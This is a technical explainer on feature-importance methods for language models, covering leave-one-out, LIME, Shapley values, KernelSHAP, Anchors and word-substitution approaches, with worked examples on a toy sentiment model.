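# Feature-importance methods for language models: input perturbation, rationale extraction, gradient and hidden-state attribution, and attention weights

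## What does it mean to say that a word was important to a model's prediction?

Feature-importance methods are techniques for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on when it produced a particular output. For a language model, the parts are words, and the result often looks like the original text with some words highlighted. Developers use these methods to debug models and to catch those that reach correct answers through accidental cues in their training data. Auditors and people affected by an automated decision may also want to know what it was based on.

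### From text to a score

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives equations for these two parts. Each part adds its result to the vector already at that position. A position's vector at an inner layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden states into the model's raw scores, called logits. There is one logit for every token in the vocabulary if the model writes text, or one for every class, such as "positive review" and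 "negative review", if it is a classifier.

Attention combines information from different positions, so a hidden state soon contains information about more than one word. In "The film was not bad", the hidden state at "bad" can carry information about "not" after a single layer. The model's score depends on these mixed states, but an explanation has to attribute the score to the input words.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) defines a feature-importance explanation as a function that takes an input of *d* tokens and one chosen output *c*, and returns an importance score, a real number, for each token. Each explanation covers only one output, so a translation of twenty tokens needs twenty explanations. Most methods let the user choose *c*, so the user can ask which tokens supported "positive" even when the model answered "negative". Some methods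 work on the embeddings and produce a score for every dimension of each token's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers usually combine these into one score per token.

Other methods don't score words but select a subset of them, called a rationale, and present it as the evidence for the prediction. For example, a model that rates beers from reviews might select one phrase as evidence for its smell rating and another for its taste rating. These scores and rationales are both local explanations, meaning that they concern a single prediction, so a word's score in one sentence may not carry over to another. A global explanation would describe how the model behaves on all inputs.

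### Four families of methods

*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) sorts feature-importance methods into four families, which differ in the source of their evidence.

Input perturbation measures a word's importance by removing or replacing the word, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. A large change means the word was important. LIME, a well-known variant, hides many random sets of words, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. Perturbation needs no access to the inside of the model. Companies that sell the use of a model through an interface expose neither its gradients nor its attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out, so perturbation is the main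 option for those models. However, it requires extra runs, and their number becomes prohibitive when the model writes long answers.

In rationale extraction, the important words are the ones the model selects before it makes a prediction, so importance isn't measured afterward. The model has two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector produces a mask, a list of zeros and ones marking which words to keep, and the predictor receives only those words. The two parts are trained together to make correct predictions, usually with a penalty for keeping too many words or scattered ones.

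The third family works backwards from the output through the model's computation. One branch uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as a token's embedding changes. Another branch passes the score itself back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the hidden states that produced it, until all of it reaches the input tokens. The quantity passed back is usually called relevance. Many of these methods need only one forward pass and one backward pass, however long the text is, but they need access to the model's internals. Luo and colleagues call this family "attribution methods", although most other authors use "attribution" for assigning importance scores by any method.

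Attention weights are the fourth source. For each position, an attention block computes how much to take from every other position, and these proportions can be read directly from the model. Bastings and Filippova (2020) object in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the weights describe only one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from several words, whereas gradient, relevance and perturbation methods typically cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights measure importance at all.

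Other surveys group these methods differently. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses five families. It places perturbation under "counterfactual intervention", gradients and relevance under "backpropagation-based methods", attention under the analysis of a model's internal structures, and models that select their own evidence under "self-explanatory models". The fifth family, similarity-based methods, explains a prediction through similar examples, so it does not address which words mattered.

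### Post hoc and built-in explanations

Perturbation, gradients and relevance are post hoc methods. They explain a model's predictions after it has been trained, without changing the model, so they cannot reduce its accuracy. They can also be used after something has gone wrong, which Madsen and colleagues consider valuable in legal proceedings. Critics reply that a model that wasn't designed to be explained may not have an explanation of the kind people want, and that post hoc methods can produce a false one.

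Rationale extraction builds the explanation into the model. For example, *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) classifies very long texts, some of nearly a million tokens. The system cuts a document into overlapping excerpts, 256 tokens long in most experiments, scores every excerpt, and in its standard form bases the decision on the top-scoring excerpt for each class. A reader can then check those few excerpts, which is easier than checking highlights across a million tokens. However, the method doesn't identify which words within an excerpt led to its selection. To find them, Cadigan and colleagues had to use integrated gradients, a post hoc method.

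Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise readers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, and to hold built-in explanations to the same standard as post hoc ones. Their example is attention, which is part of the model itself. Some researchers considered it interpretable by design until later experiments cast doubt on this.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

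Jacovi and Goldberg's standard for an explanation is faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe that the model weighed the right factors when it may not have.

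Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could understand it. If we instead asked people which words they themselves would rely on and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

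An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with highlighted words, distrust those with highlighted punctuation, and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Conversely, an explanation that looks odd can be faithful. If a method gives its highest scores to "the" and "a" in a film review, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data. People cannot tell which by looking at the highlights, so researchers have had to devise other tests of faithfulness.

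### Several meanings of "important"

Even a perfectly faithful method has to be faithful about something, and "this word was important" can mean at least four different things.

Two of them concern how the prediction changes when words are replaced or added. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) define a word's necessity as the probability that replacing it changes the prediction, given texts close to the original that contain the word and receive the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word produces the original prediction, given nearby texts that lack the word and receive a different prediction. Their example is a hate speech classifier applied to the sentence "I hate women". In an ideal classifier, "women" has fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have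 low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

A single importance score would not distinguish necessity from sufficiency. If a classifier treats "women" as close to sufficient, it is likely to flag harmless sentences about women. If the word has low necessity, the classifier is more likely to flag insults aimed at vegetables or cocktails. Balkır and colleagues found that the two scores corresponded to these different kinds of false alarm in the detectors they examined. A word can also be sufficient without being necessary. In "a superb, wonderful film", each adjective may be enough for a positive verdict, in which case neither is necessary.

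The third meaning is sensitivity, or how strongly the output reacts to a very small change in the input. The fourth is a share of the total, or how much of the output the word accounts for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate these with an example from finance. Suppose that capital in ten years will be

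C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. An extra dollar in the second investment yields 10 dollars and an extra dollar in the first only 1.05, so C is far more sensitive to x₂. Now suppose that someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which the first investment accounts for 105,000 and the second for 10,000. The ranking has flipped, and both rankings are correct. One tells the investor where to put the next dollar and the other where the existing money came from.

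Sensitivity can even be zero for a feature that accounts for the entire output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example with a single input x, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the derivative is 0 because a small change in x doesn't change the output. Yet the entire output of 1 is due to x, since the output at x = 0 would be 0.

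Methods that assign each word a share of the prediction compare the model's output with its output on a baseline, a reference input such as a sequence of all-zero embeddings, and divide the difference among the words. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up exactly to that difference. A different baseline generally gives different scores for the same prediction, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but some is to be expected when methods define importance differently. *Null importance* (2026) concludes, for feature importance in general, that researchers should not substitute one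 method for another, or rank methods against each other, unless they know that the methods target the same notion of importance.

### A toy model for "The film was not bad"

Negation shows how these meanings can differ. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained a neural network to judge the sentiment of reviews, and it rated "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gave "not" a positive influence on that prediction. A reader who applied this to a sentence with "not good" would have been wrong, because "not" had no such influence there. Instead of separate scores, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the network will answer "positive" with a probability of at least 95%, almost regardless of the other words. The rule treats the two words together as important, in the sense that they are sufficient for the prediction.

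A much smaller model, applied to the sentence "The film was not bad", has the same property. It produces a positive-sentiment score, where above zero means a positive review and below zero a negative one. Only two of the sentence's five words affect the score.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither "not" nor "bad" | 0 |
| "not" alone | −1 |
| "bad" alone | −2 |
| both "not" and "bad" | +1 |

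"The", "film" and "was" do nothing, whether they are present or absent. As a formula, the model is

F = −n − 2b + 4nb,

where n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same for "bad". The first two terms belong to one word each, and both are negative. The last term is an interaction, an effect that the words have jointly and that is not the sum of their separate effects. It is zero unless both words are there, and it alone makes the full sentence positive. The formula also accepts values of n and b between 0 and 1. No sentence contains half a "not", but gradient methods need such in-between values, because they work with changes smaller than a whole word.

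## How are importance scores computed by removing or replacing words?

Perturbation methods differ in how they alter a text and how they turn the model's outputs into scores. The simplest method removes one word at a time. Methods that remove words in combination can detect effects that single removals miss, but a text of M words has 2^M possible subsets, so the computation needed can grow very quickly.

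In the formulas below, F(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. The user has to decide how to remove the other words, for example by deleting them or by replacing each one with a placeholder token or a more neutral word. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. Text with missing words may also be unlike anything in a real model's training data. The toy model for "The film was not bad" avoids both problems because its table gives a score for every combination of words.

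### Leave-one-out erasure

Leave-one-out gives word i the score

F(all words) − F(all words except i).

This takes M + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each shortened version. The toy model gives the full sentence a score of +1. Without "not" the score falls to −2, so "not" gets 1 − (−2) = 3. Without "bad" it falls to −1, so "bad" gets 1 − (−1) = 2. The other three words get 0.

These scores correctly give the effect of deleting either word, but they don't divide the output between the words. They add up to 5, while the full sentence scores only 1 more than an empty text. The sum is too large because the interaction adds 4 when both words are present, and deleting either word removes all 4, so leave-one-out counts the interaction twice.

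Redundant words cause the opposite error. Suppose a second toy model gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the score at 1, so each word gets an importance of 0, even though together they account for the entire score.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to three recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads a text word by word. The networks rated the sentiment of phrases and sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues measured how erasing a word changed the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. In the sign convention of their results, the formula is

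importance = (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word,

averaged over all test examples that contain the word. Erasing "greatest" gave a score of 9.5 in the most accurate network, 5.6 in the next and 0.7 in the least accurate. Li and colleagues concluded that the better networks were more sensitive to sentiment words. Part of the gap may come from the formula, however. A network that is already confident in the correct label starts with a small loss, and dividing by a small number inflates the ratio.

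This version compares the output with the correct label rather than the model's own answer, so it can also show which words mislead a model. Annotators labeled the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" as negative. Erasing "revelatory" reduced the loss by 90%, for a score of −0.90. Other words with strongly negative scores included "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where an insult is part of a compliment.

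To study words that act together, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's prediction. In the second toy model, that set is "excellent" and "superb", so the search detects their joint effect, which leave-one-out misses. Because checking every possible set is infeasible for long texts, they used reinforcement learning to train another network to choose which words to delete. The network earned a reward only if the prediction changed, and deleting more words reduced the reward. On hotel reviews, it tended to delete opinions about the aspect being rated, such as the location or the service, though for one model it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. The search is approximate, so it may not find the smallest set, and it doesn't score the individual words within the set.

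### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, to approximate any classifier in the neighborhood of one input. For text, it works in four steps:

1. Draw N random masks. For each one, choose at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
2. Run the model on each masked text and record its output for the class of interest.
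3. Give each masked text z a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text x. The setting σ determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimizes the sum of π(z) · (F(z) − g(z))² over all the masked texts. The coefficients w₁ to w_M are the importance scores.

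The user can also limit the explanation to K words. LIME then selects K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and refits the linear model using only those words.

Suppose first that all combinations of "not" and "bad" have equal weight. The best linear fit to the toy model is then

g = −1 + 1n + 0b.

It predicts 0 for the full sentence, where the model's score is +1, and it is also off by 1 for each of the other three combinations. "Bad" gets a coefficient of 0 because it lowers the score by 2 when "not" is absent and raises it by 2 when "not" is present, so the effects cancel.

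Weighting by closeness changes the scores. If the full sentence has a weight of 1, versions missing one of the two words have 1/3, and versions missing both have 1/9, the best fit becomes −2.25 + 2n + 1b, so "not" now gets 2 and "bad" gets 1. As the weights fall off more steeply, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of 3 and 2. Changing σ therefore changes how much the scores depend on words being removed together, and there is no single correct setting. Ribeiro and colleagues chose σ by cross-validation.

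"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any product review, so the important words were already known. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The test did not measure whether LIME gave the words the right scores.

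LIME also exposed a bad classifier. A model that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The number of runs, N, does not have to grow with the length of the text, but it is large. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their simulated experiments. With 5,000, explaining a prediction from a random forest, a fairly small model, took under three seconds on a laptop. The same number of calls to a large language model would take far more computation. Increasing N can't correct for a poor linear fit. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, as the toy model is, there may be no faithful linear explanation.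 Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled texts and showing this to the user.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For text, the words are the members and the model's output is the earnings. The method starts with no words, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much each word changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

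Five words can be added in 120 orders. In half of them, "not" comes before "bad" and changes the toy model's score from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1. In the other half, "not" comes after "bad" and raises the score from −2 to +1, a contribution of +3. The average contribution of "not" is therefore +1. "Bad" contributes −2 when it comes before "not" and +2 when it comes after it, so its average is 0.

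The scores of 1 and 0 add up to the output because every order starts at F(no words) and ends at F(all words), and the changes along the way must add up to the difference. Shapley values therefore satisfy completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. They also handle redundancy better than leave-one-out. Whichever of "excellent" and "superb" comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets one half.

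A word can affect the prediction and still have a Shapley value of 0. "Bad" and "film" both get 0, although deleting "bad" turns a positive prediction into a negative one and deleting "film" changes nothing.

The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of words that come before word i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)],

where the sum covers every subset S of the other words. The second bracket is what word i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before it.

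Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. Under local accuracy, the scores plus a base value must equal the model's output. Under missingness, a word absent from the input gets no credit. Under consistency, if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall. Any additive method whose scores differ from Shapley values, as those of leave-one-out and LIME generally do, therefore lacks at least one of these properties.

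Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit. In one task, the sickness score was 5 for a patient with just a fever or just a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. Across their tasks, people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the other methods. This suggests that many people find Shapley's way of sharing credit natural, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

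The proof also assumes that the user has already decided what happens when a word is absent. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, did this by writing a neutral baseline sentence. They explained the sentiment of "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" by comparing it with "The company reported financial statement for this year". The baseline replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "this quarter" with "this year", and deletes "strong". FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text, scored the original sentence 0.94 and the baseline −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". Their sum, 0.98, equals the difference between the two scores.

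An exact calculation for three phrases takes only eight versions of the sentence. Scoring five words separately takes 32 runs, twenty words take over a million, and a hundred words take more than 10³⁰, so the values for most texts have to be estimated. One approach samples random orders and averages the changes, but the standard version makes a separate estimate for each word.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates all the Shapley values at once. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but a masked text that keeps s of the M words gets the weight

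π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of M. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text, which gives them infinite weight. In practice, this means that the linear model has to match the output exactly in those two cases. For a five-word sentence, the weight is 0.2 for texts that keep one or four words and about 0.07 for texts that keep two or three. LIME's weights favor texts that are almost complete, whereas KernelSHAP's favor almost empty ones just as strongly.

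For the toy model with just "not" and "bad", the two exact matches require w₀ = 0 and coefficients that add up to 1. Since the two texts with only one of the words have equal weights, the best fit is then 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as the Shapley values. The table compares the three linear fits.

| Words present | Model's score | Equal weights: −1 + n | Closeness weights: −2.25 + 2n + b | KernelSHAP: n |
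|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −1 | −2.25 | 0 |
| "not" alone | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| "bad" alone | −2 | −1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| both | +1 | 0 | +0.75 | 1 |

No linear model can match all four scores, because none can represent the interaction. Equal weights spread the error evenly across the four texts, while closeness weights leave most of it on the empty text. KernelSHAP matches the scores for the empty and full texts exactly but is off by 2 for each single-word text. Its coefficients equal those of the equally weighted fit only because the interaction involves two words. If an effect required three words to be present together, KernelSHAP would assign each word a third of it, and the equally weighted fit would assign each a quarter.

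Using every subset would still take 2^M model runs, so KernelSHAP normally uses a random sample. In the procedure that *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes, the program draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(M − s)), picks a random subset of that size and runs the model on it. It repeats this many times (20,000 in that paper's experiments) and then solves the regression. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for Shapley values, describes a common improvement, which is to also run the model on each sampled subset's complement, the words that the subset leaves out. This pairing greatly reduces the random variation in the estimates.

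Sampling works well here because each run helps to estimate all M scores (*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, 2024). In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer runs to reach similar accuracy than estimating each feature separately. The number of runs needed also depends on the model, because the sampling error comes from interactions between words. If every word had a separate, fixed effect, the estimate would be exact once the sampled subsets were varied enough to determine the regression (*Shapley Values*, 2025).

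Recent papers bound how the number of runs needed grows with the number of features, M. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which samples subsets with different probabilities than KernelSHAP and had about half its error on average. Its accuracy guarantee requires a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than M. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives bounds for both methods. Once the number of runs is on the order of M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP, or M log² M for Leverage SHAP, the mean squared error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs. These growth rates don't give the number of runs a particular text needs, but they are far below 2^M. According to its documentation, which Madsen and colleagues cite, another variant called Partition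 SHAP needs about M² runs, which would be 400 for a text of twenty words.

### Anchors

Anchors returns a rule, such as the one about "not" and "bad", instead of a score for each word. A rule's precision is the probability that the model gives the same answer when the words in the rule stay and the others change at random. Its coverage is the proportion of randomly altered texts that contain all its words. Ribeiro and colleagues search for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

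In their paper, random words of the same part of speech replace the words outside the rule, with similar words more likely to be chosen. By default, the published code uses a simpler method, replacing each word outside the rule with a placeholder with probability one half, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) explain in *A Sea of Words*. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that, because of this sampling, the shortest rule has the greatest coverage. Each extra word halves the share of altered texts that the rule covers.

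The toy model gives a positive verdict only when both "not" and "bad" are present. In this version, with no words fixed, both appear in a quarter of the altered texts, so the precision is 0.25. Fixing either "not" or "bad" raises it to 0.5, and fixing both raises it to 1. Fixing "film" doesn't change the precision. The shortest rule that reaches 0.95 is therefore "not" and "bad" together.

For a real model, the program has to estimate precision from samples. It starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. A statistical procedure assigns more model runs to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and sampling continues until the estimates are reliable enough to tell whether a rule reaches the threshold. The number of runs varies with the text and the model. Each explanation in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

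Unlike a list of scores, a rule makes clear where it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by asking 26 students to predict a model's behavior on new examples, with the option of answering "I don't know". For a model that answered questions about a picture, the students' predictions were 93% correct after seeing one anchor, 57.5% after one LIME explanation and 61.5% with no explanation. They made predictions for only 32% of the questions with an anchor, compared with 72% with LIME, so anchors appear to have helped mainly by showing them when not to guess. On a dataset about personal income, however, students who had seen two explanations were slightly more accurate with LIME than with anchors.

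A rule can also leave out relevant words. In the second toy model, "excellent" and "superb" each have a precision of 1 on their own. Anchors would return only one of them, so the reader wouldn't learn that the other was also sufficient. Lopardo and colleagues studied an idealized version of Anchors that checks every possible rule, applied to classifiers based on word frequencies. They proved that words the classifier ignores never appear in the rule. But an important word can be missing if it occurs many times in the text, because random replacement rarely removes every copy. LIME avoids this by removing every copy of a word at once.

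Predictions close to the boundary between two classes cause a different problem, because almost any change can reverse them. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor listed nine of the person's twelve attributes, so a reader learns little from it except that the decision was close.

### When the output is random

The methods above treat F(S) as a fixed number, but a chatbot usually chooses each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine how this affects Shapley values. To get a number from each text answer, they use a separate small model to turn the answer into a vector, then measure how similar that vector is to the one for the full prompt's answer. If removing part of the prompt changes the answer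 a lot, that part was important.

Randomness breaks completeness. With two words, the Shapley values are

"not": ½[F(not) − F(none)] + ½[F(both) − F(bad)]

"bad": ½[F(bad) − F(none)] + ½[F(both) − F(not)].

Adding the two lines cancels F(not) and F(bad), leaving F(both) − F(none). But this only works if F(not) and F(bad) each have the same value in both lines. If the model is rerun for each line and "bad" alone scores −2 in the first and −1 in the second, "not" gets 1 and "bad" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

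Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the first result for each subset and using it throughout. The scores then add up again, but they still depend on which result came first. For example, the scores are 1 and 0 if the stored result for "bad" alone is −2, but 0.5 and 0.5 if it is −1. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored results can make a model seem less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers for each subset makes the scores more stable but requires more runs, and it restores completeness only if the program stores and reuses the averages.

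Storing and reusing results also reduces the number of runs. For a prompt with ten parts, it takes 1,024 runs instead of the 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 needed to calculate each part's Shapley value separately. For longer prompts, Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding window. The program calculates Shapley values among w neighboring parts while keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged, then moves the window by one part and repeats, averaging the results. A window of one is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley values. Ten parts with a window of three take about 64 runs.

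Using a window reduces the number of runs but sacrifices completeness. With a window of two words, "not" in the toy sentence gets 3 when it shares the window with "was", because "bad" is always present, and 1 when it shares the window with "bad". Its average is 2, while "bad" gets 0, so the total is 2 instead of 1. Scores also depend on word position, so two words with identical effects can get different scores.

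Naudot and colleagues compared these variants on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, asking it to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. Their reference was Shapley values calculated with a new answer for every run. The version with stored results agreed with the reference most consistently as the number of symptoms varied, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three was in between. Because the reference was itself random and the test involved only one model, the results illustrate the trade-off but don't establish how large it is elsewhere. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both full Shapley versions, and roughly in proportion to it for leave-one-out and the sliding window. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need even more computation, since they repeat that work in every run.

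## Can a model's answer on text with missing words be trusted?

A real model, unlike the toy one, has learned mostly from complete sentences. Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "film" leaves "The was not bad", which is off-distribution (unlike the model's training data). If the score drops, the cause may be the missing word or the odd text that remains.

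Suppose a variant of the toy model subtracts 1 from its score whenever any of the five words is missing. The full sentence still scores +1, but removing "film" lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out would then give "film" an importance of 1, although the word has no effect on the sentiment. "The" and "was" would also get 1, and the scores of "not" and "bad" would rise from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3.

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives a similar example of a hypothetical classifier that rates all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and changes the rating to negative, so many words look important. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change the rating, so few words look important. Both results reflect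 the classifier's response to grammar. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) argues that this problem is especially difficult for text because language models have become more sensitive to syntax.

### Ways to fill the gap

A program can delete a word and close the gap, or replace it with a special token. A mask token stands for a hidden word, an unknown-word token stands for one outside the vocabulary, and a padding token normally fills unused space. The program can also replace the word's embedding with a zero vector, keep the word but block other positions from attending to it, or substitute words that a language model predicts for that position.

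Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five of these options in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that learn by filling in hidden words, and trained them further to judge film reviews or to decide how two sentences relate. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. They removed the same tokens for every option, so any difference in accuracy between options came from the replacement.

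Mask tokens and blocked attention worked best. On film reviews, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention. Substitutes from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though they are meant to keep the text natural. But accuracy may be a poor measure of naturalness here, because a substitute can produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and a model that classifies that sentence correctly is then marked wrong against the original label.

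Recent papers still remove words in different ways. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the removed tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, for example in place of "green" in "He is a green hand", and states that this avoids off-distribution artifacts. Whether it does depends on the model's training. BERT was first trained to fill in masked words, but later training on complete texts may partly erase what it learned about mask tokens. Most models that generate text from left to right never learned to treat a mask token as missing information.

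### Substitutes from a language model

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for classifiers in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Instead of asking what happens without a word, it asks what happens on average when other likely words take its place. To score word i for class c, the program follows four steps:

1. Hide word i and use BERT to calculate p(w | rest), the probability of each vocabulary token w in that position given the rest of the text.
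2. Put each token w in the gap, run the classifier and record its probability for the class, p(c | w, rest).
3. Average these results, giving likely tokens more weight: p(c | rest) = Σ p(w | rest) · p(c | w, rest), where the sum covers every token w.
4. Calculate the importance score, log₂ odds(p(c | full text)) − log₂ odds(p(c | rest)), where odds(p) = p/(1 − p).

In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token reduced this to 0.890. On the scale in step 4, the comma would get a score of about 2.5, meaning the odds fell almost sixfold. Replacing the comma with "a", a likely substitute, left the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" reduced the probability to 0.457, but this had little effect on the average because BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position.

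Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had labeled neutral received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with the padding token. This suggests that input marginalization reduces false alarms, but the result is mainly evidence that its explanations are plausible to people, since a classifier may rely on words that people consider neutral. Kim and colleagues also found that replacing the highest-scoring words reduced the classifier's confidence faster when the scores came from input marginalization. That test may have favored their method because both used BERT to choose the replacement words.

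The scores also depend on the language model that proposes the substitutes. With standard BERT, "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 in two positive reviews. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier hadn't changed.

The full calculation needs 30,522 runs of the classifier for each token. Ignoring substitutes with a probability below 0.00001 reduces this to an average of 791 and barely changes the scores. A twenty-token sentence would still need about 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

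Harbecke and Alt independently proposed a similar method, OLM, which uses BERT to sample 100 substitutes for each word. The word's importance is the classifier's probability with the original word minus its average probability with the substitutes. A second score, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of the probabilities across the substitutes. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, regardless of the original word.

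Their example is a negative review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" had little effect on RoBERTa's prediction, but OLM gave the word a high score. When "cold" or "old" replaced it, the model still classified the review as negative with near certainty. When "warm" or "beautiful" replaced it, the predicted probability that the review was negative fell below 0.001. Both results can be correct, because deletion tests whether the rest of the review is negative enough without "forced", while OLM compares "forced" with other words that could have been there.

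The average correlation between OLM and deletion scores was 0.60 when the task was to relate two sentences, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging whether sentences were grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality is unsurprising, since deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

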